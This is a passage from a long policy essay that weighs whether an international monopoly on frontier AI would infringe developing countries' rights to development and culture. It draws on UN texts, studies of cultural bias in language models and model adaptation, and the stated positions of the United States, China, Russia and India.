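UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), a chapter of a report on technology and innovation, has the fullest list of demands. UNCTAD looked at seven major international AI initiatives, such as the principles of the Group of 20 and the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of them. It also reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control more than two thirds of the world's cloud computing, and that in late 2024 Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the chips behind most AI.

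UNCTAD proposes, among other things:

- a shared computing facility on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, to give countries fair access to AI infrastructure;
- a global hub for training, technical help and technology transfer, modelled on an existing UN network for climate technology;
- common stores of open data and open-source software;
- more cooperation among developing countries themselves, including regional research centres.

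UNCTAD's CERN proposal would add a laboratory without closing any, so it isn't the international monopoly it sounds like. CERN itself doesn't stop any country from building a particle accelerator at home. A government that favors the proposal has therefore not agreed to give up anything.

### What the UN has provided so far

In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, and promised in it to set up a scientific panel and a regular policy meeting on AI. The General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025, after talks led by Spain and Costa Rica, and excluded military AI from their scope. Members have also passed a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building.

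The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 163 countries sent delegations and that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report, which should give governments a common body of evidence. This is an improvement for the 118 countries outside every earlier initiative, because they can now put questions and objections to the countries that build frontier AI and don't have to rely on those countries for their facts.

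For now, the two bodies give developing countries a good place to raise complaints, but neither can make rules, and neither has chips or money to hand out. Tony Oweke, who helped negotiate both as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that governments could not review and perhaps strengthen the bodies' mandates until 2027 or 2028. Nighat Dad, a former member of the panel, said that the power to slow AI development remains with a few companies and the governments that host them. The United States' open rejection of global AI governance makes matters worse.

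### The argument in steps

Put together, the historical claim and the recent speeches suggest an argument against a monopoly along these lines:

1. Every state may choose its own means of development and control the economic activity on its territory.
2. A country that can use a technology but not make it depends on whoever does make it.
3. Frontier AI will matter so much that this dependence would hold back a country's development.
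4. An international monopoly would make the dependence permanent.
5. Neither access nor money from the monopoly would make up for it.
6. So a monopoly would take from developing countries something they have a right to keep.

The claim that states may choose their own means of development is well supported. Article 7 of the Charter says nearly that, and training a model is surely an economic activity. But the Charter also limits this freedom. Article 30, which passed in committee by 126 votes to none, makes states responsible for seeing that activities on their territory do not damage the environment of other states. The principle that a country's development should not injure its neighbours extends easily from pollution to a training run that might release something dangerous. Whether it justifies a ban depends on how dangerous frontier AI is, which the argument above leaves out.

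A government can agree to limit its use of a right even if that right is inalienable. The UN General Assembly has used the word "inalienable" for both economic sovereignty and the Right to Development, which could be read to mean that no government can sign these rights away. But its 1962 resolution called sovereignty over natural resources inalienable and still required states to honour the investment agreements they had freely made. A country can lease out an oilfield for thirty years and remain sovereign over its oil. By the same logic, it could agree not to train frontier models for some years, although a commitment with no way out would be harder to defend.

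The dependence premises are weaker, because countries can benefit from technology they don't make. Singapore became rich without building airliners, and most countries with good hospitals don't manufacture scanners. Estimates of what AI could do for poor countries are mostly about using it. In the same Straits Times report, the World Bank expects developing countries could gain a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly close their gaps in power, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years in the right circumstances. Both numbers are doubtful, and the first seems wildly optimistic, but a lack of electricity and skills would be an obstacle whether a model came from California or an international laboratory.

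The UN texts recognise a freedom to build frontier AI, which states already have because no rule forbids it. They also support helping countries develop their own technology, but in forms suited to each country's economy and needs. For most developing countries, that would mean something much smaller than a frontier model, such as a speech system for farmers who speak Hausa. The texts most firmly support a share in the benefits and a say in the rules, and a monopoly could in principle offer both.

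Article 17 of the Charter, which passed by 130 votes to none, is awkward for supporters of a monopoly. It calls for help to developing countries to be free of conditions that derogate from their sovereignty, and a country that gets AI only if it promises never to build any is accepting such a condition. Supporters can answer that this is a bargain between equals rather than aid, and that every member makes the same promise. They can also cite Article 15, which pairs disarmament under international control with spending the savings on development. It suggests that the governments that wrote the Charter weren't opposed to giving things up as long as every country did.

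### A buyer with one seller

The most persuasive part of the objection is that a country barred from developing frontier AI will always have to buy it on the seller's terms. This argument doesn't depend on the UN texts.

Suppose Ghana's hospitals run on a system from the international body, and the body doubles the price or cuts Ghana off after a political quarrel. Today the hospitals could switch from an American company to a Chinese one, or run an open-weight model on rented machines. If the body had a monopoly, they could only fall back on older models. Ghana may well lose more when China gives up the right to develop frontier AI than when Ghana does.

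Supporters would point out that small customers already fare badly in the market. UNCTAD observes that technology companies have much more reason to cooperate with governments in large markets than with those in small ones. Several AI companies also forbid customers to use a model's output to train a competing model, a restriction much like the contract terms the Group of 77 once tried to outlaw. A company in California owes Ghana only what their contract requires, whereas Ghana would be a member of an international body, and the body's treaty could fix prices and forbid it to cut members off without a hearing.

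That is a good reply if the treaty contains such rules and someone other than the body itself enforces them. Without them, Ghana would be better off with several indifferent sellers than with one. The freedom to build is a poor substitute for such rules in any case, because India could credibly threaten to build a rival frontier model and Ghana could not.

### Asking for rules

Most of these speakers ask for stronger international rules and more say in writing them, and do not seem to be defending a right to build without limits. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, joined leaders from the Global South in urging coordinated global action on AI, while President Trump told the same gathering that the dangers were overblown. Kenya and South Africa supported the Finnish call for control.

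The development specialist Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah makes the case more fully in the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*. He argues that most countries in the Global South use frontier models but don't produce them, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. He wants them to press for safety tests, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, a formal voice for countries without frontier laboratories, and tested emergency powers to suspend a system. Rules like these would restrict developers of frontier AI, few of which would be in Africa, so a government in Accra can support them while giving up almost none of its own freedom.

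For the same reason, supporters of a monopoly can't cite these speeches as support for their plan. Wagner objected to being a mere user, which is what most members would be under the MAGIC design. In the debate over the UN's scientific panel, as CSIS describes it, many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit, while many governments of the Global South stressed sovereignty and the right of states to shape the panel. The panel only writes reports, and governments that were this careful about who writes them would probably want far more control over a laboratory that had the world's only frontier models.

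## Culture and language as grounds for refusal

A government might be willing to rely on foreign AI to read X-rays but refuse to rely on it to teach its children history. Developers choose the text that a model learns from, hire people to rate its answers and write principles for it to follow. Those choices affect which languages it handles well, what it leaves out, and what it recommends when nobody has specified whose standards to apply. If one international body made every frontier model, schools, courts and newsrooms in different countries would all start from the same defaults.

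People already worry about this in a market with several developers. An expert group that reported to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, warned that unbalanced training data reproduce stereotypes and foster monocultures, according to Observer's *UNESCO’s A.I. Report Considers How Technology Can Serve Culture* (2026). A monopoly would also leave users no other developer to switch to, though switching only helps if developers' models differ noticeably.

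### Whose right it is

Article 1 is the same in the UN's two 1966 human rights covenants, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights. It gives all peoples the right of self-determination, under which they "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". The covenants bind the states that joined them, unlike the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development.

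Two campaign groups, IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice, make the most ambitious use of this right in the AI debate. Their *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study* (2025) argues that cultural self-determination lets a people shape its way of life through its choices about science and technology, as well as preserve its heritage. If that's right, a ban on building frontier AI removes one of those choices, though agreeing to the ban could also be such a choice.

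Neither covenant defines a people, and some governments have preferred a narrow definition. When India joined in 1979, it declared that self-determination belonged only to peoples under foreign domination, and not to "a section of a people or nation". The right is also hard to enforce. In 1984 Bernard Ominayak, chief of the Lubicon Lake Band, a Cree community in Alberta, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that oil and gas exploration was destroying the band's way of life. The Committee decided in 1990 that an individual could not use its complaints procedure to claim self-determination. It instead found that Canada had violated Article 27 of the covenant on civil and political rights, which protects the right of members of minorities to enjoy their culture and use their language. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) sets out broader rights, including control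 over cultural heritage, but it isn't a treaty.

States can appeal to UNESCO's 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, which affirms their sovereign right to protect and promote cultural expressions on their territory. UNESCO's members adopted it by 148 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against. Its drafters were thinking mostly of films, music and books, though guidelines from 2017 extended it to digital media. France could cite it to justify paying for a French-language model. It would be much less useful against an international monopoly, because Article 20 leaves the parties' obligations under other treaties unchanged, so a state that had signed a monopoly treaty would still be bound by it.

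The rights that best fit the cultural objection belong to peoples and minorities, but governments would make the objection in negotiations. This mismatch is often harmless, but IT for Change and its co-author report that Kenya's culture department used AI-generated pictures of Maasai men wearing a neck bracelet that traditionally only women wear. A foreign developer probably made the system, but a Kenyan ministry published the pictures, and a national model under the same ministry might have done no better. Alexandra Xanthaki, the UN's special rapporteur on cultural rights, has written to 29 countries about alleged violations of those rights. According to her 2025 report to the UN, one theme of the letters was whether Indigenous peoples and others could take full part in decisions about development policies that affect their cultural life.

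A government can invoke cultural sovereignty to keep its right to develop frontier AI, then use that freedom against its own minorities. A Uyghur speaker might well prefer an AI whose defaults were set by an international body to one whose defaults were set by the Chinese government. The cultural objection is most convincing when the people whose culture is at stake make it themselves, or at least had a real say in what their government demands.

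### What models recommend

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first large comparisons of a model's answers with national surveys. Researchers at Anthropic put 2,556 multiple-choice questions to one of the company's models. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1 per cent, whereas 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose it. Most of the training text was in English, and most of the people who rated the model's answers were North Americans.

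That model is long out of date, but the pattern seems to have persisted. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts came from imaginary users in ten countries and were in English or the local language. Two other AI models scored the 840 answers from 1 (put the group first) to 5 (put yourself first), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with each country's responses to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll.

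The models' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. By contrast, the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese people now say they are. Their advice on challenging a manager at work was slightly more deferential than expected from the surveys.

These numbers are rough. They come from one independent researcher, who had to match the arranged-marriage dilemma with a survey question about divorce, and the two scoring models' ratings agreed only moderately. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on dilemmas with two defensible answers and found that changing the framing could shift scores by more than 20 per cent of the scale, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same. It is therefore safer to rank models by individualism than to rely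 on a specific figure such as the 1.85-point distance from Nigeria.

It's also far from obvious that advice should match the national average. A woman who asks a chatbot about an arranged marriage may well be looking for a way out of it, and she has rights too. The surveys show that models lean in a particular direction, and a society may reasonably want a say in that, but the surveys don't establish that the majority view would be the better default.

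A bigger problem for the cultural objection is that the developer seems to matter little. GPT-5.4 and Claude come from competing companies, yet their average gaps were almost identical, at 0.92 and 0.89 points. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared small open-weight models from the United States, Poland and China with survey answers from the same three countries, splitting respondents into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. No model did best on its home country, and the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst of all on Chinese respondents. It was also by far the smallest of the three, which may explain part of this. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how Chinese and American models translate Chinese political texts, cites earlier research in which models grouped more by the methods their developers used to shape their behaviour than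 by the developers' nationality.

A country that builds its own model can't assume the model will reflect its values, but it gains the power to correct the model if it doesn't reflect them. Under a monopoly, only the international body might have that power.

### Smaller languages

The language problem is easier to demonstrate, because people with different values can still agree that an answer in Yoruba is wrong. The UN's scientific panel on AI wrote in its first report that models tend to support only a few of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to Mail.ru's *Эксперты ООН видят угрозу в сосредоточении разработок ИИ в нескольких странах*. Much of the problem comes from the training data. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an audit of more than 1,800 training datasets in which creators from Africa and South America accounted for less than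 0.2 per cent.

OpenAI has published scores on a multiple-choice exam that professionals translated from English. In the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the strongest version scored about 91 per cent in Spanish, 88 in Swahili and 81 in Yoruba. GPT-4o, from the previous year, scored only about 62 per cent in Yoruba. A translated exam overstates the models' ability, because it doesn't test whether they can write natural Yoruba or know much about Nigeria. Still, Yoruba speakers gained a lot in about a year from a model built outside Nigeria, so although frontier progress elsewhere can create a gap between languages, it can also narrow it.

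Speakers of small languages also tend to pay more to use language models. Models process text in fragments called tokens, which developers choose before training begins, usually to suit the languages that dominate their data. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Companies generally charge by the token, and more tokens mean slower answers. This is one of the few cultural disadvantages that date back to the start of training, although engineers can later add new tokens to a model and train it further.

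### Three local projects

Switzerland's Apertus is the best-known model that a public body has built from scratch on these grounds. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the national supercomputing centre, using Swiss public money, and released it in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. About 40 per cent of the data was not in English. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) presents Apertus as infrastructure that any country can build on, because the developers published the weights, the data and the training method.

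Singapore started the same way. In 2023 a government-funded programme, AI Singapore, trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch to serve Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Tamil. For later versions, it took other companies' open-weight models, first Meta's Llama and then Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and trained them further on text from the region. Although Singapore has money and good engineers, it apparently decided that adapting a stronger foreign model would serve its neighbours better than building a weaker one of its own.

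In New Zealand, Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to Māori tribes in the far north, built speech recognition for the Māori language. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech for it in ten days. The government later gave the project 13 million New Zealand dollars over seven years. The system was nothing close to a frontier model, and Te Hiku built it with open-source software from abroad. It kept the recordings under a licence that requires any use of them to benefit Māori. Because the state funded the work but the community kept control, the arrangement avoids much of the conflict between a people's right and a government's.

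### How far adaptation goes

If adapting a shared model can meet these needs, the cultural objection supports a right to adapt models rather than a right to develop frontier AI. Stauffacher thinks it can, arguing that fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) delivers most of the developmental value at a fraction of the cost. He doesn't measure this, but others have measured how far adaptation changes a model's expressed values.

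The simplest way to reduce a model's cultural bias is to tell it which country's people to imitate. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five OpenAI models ten survey questions, first as an average human being and then as an average person from each of 107 countries and territories. They plotted the answers on a two-dimensional map of cultural values. Naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance from the real answers from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. For Finland, where the model's default answers were already close to the real ones, it rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Naming the country brought the recent models closer to the real answers for 71 to 81 per cent of countries. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the method with open-weight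 models and also found improvements for many countries.

Changing the language of the prompt is less reliable. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the model's answers still resembled American opinion more than Russian opinion. Jeripity Venkata found that using the local language made Claude's advice a little less individualist and Gemini's a little more so.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and it can take little data and computing time. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned each model on fewer than 1,200 examples for the five groups it represented worst, which took under 15 minutes on one chip. The Polish model's error fell by 16.8 per cent, and its representation of all five groups improved. But the groups it represented worst changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people.

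Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a more serious side effect. They fine-tuned six small models on survey answers from 14 countries, then asked the models to answer as particular people, such as a Chinese woman who works as a teacher. Fine-tuning brought every model's answers closer to the real ones, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the models had mostly learned to give the most popular answer, and they nearly stopped distinguishing between countries. On a measure of how much answers differed between countries, real respondents scored 37.9, the original models scored between about 17 and 31, and the fine-tuned models all scored below 11.

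That result is bad for minorities, because a ministry could report that fine-tuning had made a model agree better with the nation when it had also made the model worse at representing anyone outside the majority. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups within Singapore and found more encouraging results. Fine-tuning improved accuracy by 17.4 per cent on average for groups that were not in the training data, but on some measures it also widened the gap between the groups the model served well and those it served badly.

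Researchers have also tried to change values without retraining, by adjusting a model's internal signals as it runs. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) tests this on three open models and four target cultures. The effect varied considerably, and pushing a model along one dimension of values often moved it along another. *VISA* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on new facts can unintentionally shift its values.

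The values a model expresses are thus easy to change but hard to change precisely. A defender of national frontier development would need evidence that training from scratch does better, and none of this work provides it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes a procedure for cases where all methods that use fewer resources fail to change a model's values, and even its last resort is to continue training an existing model on selected texts.

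### A right to adapt

How much a treaty would interfere with adaptation depends on where it sets the limit. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the larger Apertus took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is six times the limit in both the MAGIC proposal and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Either would forbid Switzerland from training a successor of the same size. The cultural objection is strong against a limit this low, because the ban would stop the kind of project that the 2005 convention encourages. Stauffacher would set the threshold at 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, which would allow such projects.

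The draft treaty leaves more room for adapting existing models. Its allowance of 10^23 FLOP for further training is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 240 billion tokens, which is surely far more text than exists in Māori or Romansh. AI Singapore adapted a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters using about 200 billion tokens, which took roughly a tenth of the allowed computing power. Runs of that size might still need approval from inspectors, but most small languages are short of text and people rather than computing power.

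Groups making the cultural case at the UN mostly ask for things that fit a right to adapt AI. The UN Human Rights Office's *Call for input for EMRTD study* (2025) invited submissions for a study of AI and cultural rights by the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development, which advises the Human Rights Council. The mechanism's chair, Klentiana Mahmutaj, prepared a draft that experts discussed in New York in April 2026, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI*. South Centre's *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025) warns that monopolisation may hinder local innovation, and asks for technology transfer without restrictions that obstruct local adaptation. IT for Change and its co-author want developers to disclose their training data, and to give communities whose data contributed significantly free or preferential access and a share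 of revenue. A treaty establishing a monopoly could include these terms as well as the technology transfer South Centre requests.

It is much less certain that the international body would let members adapt its best models. The simplest way to allow this is to publish the weights, but anyone who has the weights can also train away the model's safeguards. A body that governments created because frontier AI is dangerous would have strong reason to refuse. It might release only older or weaker models. Countries could then adapt those models to their own cultures, but the models would lag behind the ones used in hospitals and ministries everywhere.

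The body could instead keep the weights and fine-tune models for its members on its own machines. Members would have to hand over their recordings, archives and textbooks, and the body could reject changes it thought unsafe. It would need to check each request, because a request to fit a model to local values could hide an attempt to weaken the model's safeguards. But the power to reject changes would also let the body decide which local values were acceptable. Te Hiku Media has already refused to give its recordings to technology companies, and an international laboratory would have to persuade it that this arrangement was different.

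## What the major powers say about international control

An international monopoly on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, the two main states building it. Neither government has offered to stop, but they give different reasons, which affect how likely each is to change its mind. An accident might persuade a government that thinks the danger is imaginary, but it would probably do less to persuade one that mainly wants to win.

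### The American refusal

The United States used to be friendlier to international cooperation on AI. In March 2024 it sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for safe and trustworthy systems, and China co-sponsored it. The tone changed under the Trump administration, as the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

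The control Kratsios rejected was much closer to an international monopoly than to anything on the UN's agenda, including its new scientific panel and policy dialogue. *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said regulation would stay in sovereign jurisdictions and the UN would provide platforms for cooperation.

American officials have since repeated the refusal. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He also saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, although the administration had not decided how, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*.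 That September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to construct a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*.

### Four American reasons

Officials usually run several reasons together, and the reasons aren't equally good.

Self-government comes up most in Kratsios's New Delhi speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI governance has to be local because it must serve the needs of particular people, and that international efforts are either purely symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination". Trump also rejected the idea of global government in his UN speech, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026).

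Any country could make this objection, whether or not it was ahead in AI, but the objection is strongest against rules that outsiders impose. A monopoly treaty would bind the United States only if it ratified the treaty, and on the reasoning of the *Wimbledon* case, ratifying would be an exercise of its sovereignty. The objection is also hard to reconcile with American export controls, which limit what Chinese companies can build, even if the controls violate no one's rights. Washington seems to be defending its own self-determination much more than self-determination in general.

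The distrust of bureaucracy is a separate point, and probably the best of the four. Kratsios told the Security Council that overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that somebody will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". In New Delhi he cited nuclear power as a technology that people abandoned out of fear, though it could have brought abundance. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 objects to burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and also to Chinese companies' attempts to influence international bodies' standards for facial recognition.

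This criticism applies more strongly to a monopoly than to any UN panel, because a monopoly would be the most centralised arrangement possible. A single developer without competitors might well be slow or oppressive, and a safety mandate wouldn't prevent that. But much the same worry applies if a handful of companies build every frontier model. Kratsios partly recognises this when he complains that a focus on safety entrenches incumbents.

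Trump's own main reason is the American lead in AI. "Whoever wins super intelligence, wins," he told the General Assembly, using his preferred name for AI, according to an extract printed by a conservative website (RedState's *Trump* (2026)). He said the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. Kratsios had given figures for the commercial side of that lead in February, saying that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly 700 billion dollars on infrastructure in 2026, and that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American platforms were abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also makes a security argument. He thinks the lead of American laboratories is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve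 humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

Only the country leading the race can give this reason. If whoever wins AI wins everything, every government that expects to lose has good grounds for stopping the race. To a Brazilian or Nigerian reader, then, Trump's sentence is a fairly strong argument for international control.

Finally, the administration doesn't believe the warnings. In 2025 Kratsios dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation, along with social equity and climate catastrophism, and in 2026 he spoke of "speculative risks". According to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*, Trump said the warnings came from the same people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within twelve years and who had promoted what he calls the Russia hoax. This argument is very weak, because many of the warnings come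 from people who build AI, and being wrong about the climate doesn't make someone wrong about AI. Trump himself said in the same speech that "we have to be careful" and that the Justice Department would step in if necessary.

Disbelief is also the reason that events could remove fastest. A disaster caused by an AI system that nobody could explain away would discredit the claim that the risks are speculative, but it would leave the other three reasons mostly intact. An American president who took the danger seriously might therefore accept strict limits and still refuse to hand frontier AI to an international body.

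### Sovereign AI on American machines

Kratsios urged each of the governments in New Delhi to pursue "sovereign AI", meaning infrastructure, data, models and policies within its own borders and under its own control. He then offered to supply much of it. He announced help with financing from several American agencies and a new World Bank fund, a branch of the Peace Corps for technical volunteers, and a National Champions Initiative to connect foreign companies to the American technology stack (the chips, data centres, models and software that an AI service needs).

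The administration openly states another purpose for the offer. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the 2025 executive order on AI exports seeks worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models to keep the United States technologically dominant. Joining a programme with that aim seems unlikely to make a country independent.

Kratsios responds that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for any country because the AI stack is too complicated. He argues that real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best technology available while making one's own decisions about it. American companies will build the infrastructure, and the buyer will own it. Ownership gives the buyer some protection. If Kenya owns a data centre and runs an open-weight model in it, nobody in Washington can delete the model. But chips wear out, and Kenya would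 need the United States to license their replacements. The best American models are usually available only on their developers' terms, and Washington showed in June 2026 that it could cut foreign users off from them.

Kratsios's definition of sovereignty also helps the case for an international monopoly on frontier development. If a country can be sovereign in AI by owning and using systems whose hardest parts come from elsewhere, then most countries could give up frontier development and lose little sovereignty. An international body could offer the same package of data centres, local data and locally adapted models. The main difference is that Kratsios leaves his customers free to develop their own technology as well, and says he wants their national champions to try.

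### The equal right that China claims

China's basic statement is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. In it, China claims a right to build AI as well as use it, stating that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". China also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and technological monopolies and unilateral coercion that disrupt the supply chain. The American chip controls, then a year old, were obviously the target.

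But the initiative is more favorable to international bodies than anything Kratsios has said. It accepts that AI should stay under human control and supports discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI.

China's later proposals have more to do with access and training:

- In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States, then under President Biden, supported it. It encourages help for developing countries and a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, and it leaves out military AI.
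- In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. This supports the UN's scientific panel and policy dialogue, and asks for more data centres, computing power and open-source technology so that the Global South can really gain access to AI and apply it.
- At the same time Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. It would promote joint research, help close the gap between rich and poor countries, and bring national rules and standards closer together. Li warned that AI might otherwise become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

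At the Security Council that September, Vice Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke straight after Kratsios and said China supported a central role for the UN in AI governance. In July 2026, Xi said no single country should dominate AI.

None of this means that China would accept a single developer. The proposed organisation would coordinate national programmes, and China has not suggested that it should replace them. In the initiative, China evidently wanted more countries to develop AI and complained that others were stopping it from doing so. Its appeal to equal rights should therefore not be read as allowing a ban on all national projects, even though such a ban would restrict every country equally.

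A non-proliferation club that excluded China would violate almost everything in the initiative, but Beijing is much less certain to refuse a club that included China. For years China denounced the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, then joined it in 1992 as one of the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Developing countries that welcome China's talk of equal rights should probably not assume that China would reject a club that excluded them.

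### Russia and India

Russia's position is close to the American one. When the Security Council first discussed AI, in July 2023, Russia's delegate opposed any supranational body to oversee it and rejected attempts by states to apply their own AI rules outside their territory. In the 2025 debate, Russia focused on inequality. Its representative said that AI could take over nearly 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and that rich countries would gain more from it than developing ones.

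In 2017 President Vladimir Putin made the same point about winning as Trump, telling Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. But he added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came first. By November 2023 he was worried about foreign models that ignored or distorted Russian culture. He said a ban on AI would not work because development would continue elsewhere. Russia isn't near the frontier, so it has less to lose from a ban than the United States or China, but it has shown no interest in one.

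India wants both international rules and a national AI programme. In Paris in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for collective global efforts to establish governance and standards for AI, a position at odds with Kratsios's. Modi also announced that India was building its own large language model, suited to its many languages, and two months later his government chose a company, Sarvam, to build one. India has long refused to give up technologies that other powers keep, most famously by staying out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It might accept limits on AI that applied equally to everyone, but it would be very unlikely to accept an agreement that barred it from developing frontier AI while other countries continued.

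### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Neither text limits which AI models either country may train.

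Even the incident channel will take some work to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult.

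Four days after the summit, the White House announced an accord with American companies. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It gives foreign governments no role, so the United States concedes nothing about its national right to develop frontier AI. If anything, the accord shows that the administration would like to handle safety through promises that American companies make to the president.

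The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had higher hopes for November, and in a speech on the 10th expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department again restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, this time including chips that Chinese companies rent remotely in overseas data centres. Beijing objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

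Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action. This would go further than the statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but he does not mention military operations. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails that neither of the other accounts mentions, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. None of the three describes a formal session of the new dialogue.

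If Bessent's version is right, the rule that a person must approve a missile strike would limit how armies use AI, and the incident channel would operate after something had gone wrong. Both measures are useful, and they suggest that the American government takes the danger more seriously than Trump's UN speech implies. But both countries could keep to them while training models as large as they liked, and the new chip rules show that Washington still wants to reduce China's ability to do so.

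### Who would be in charge

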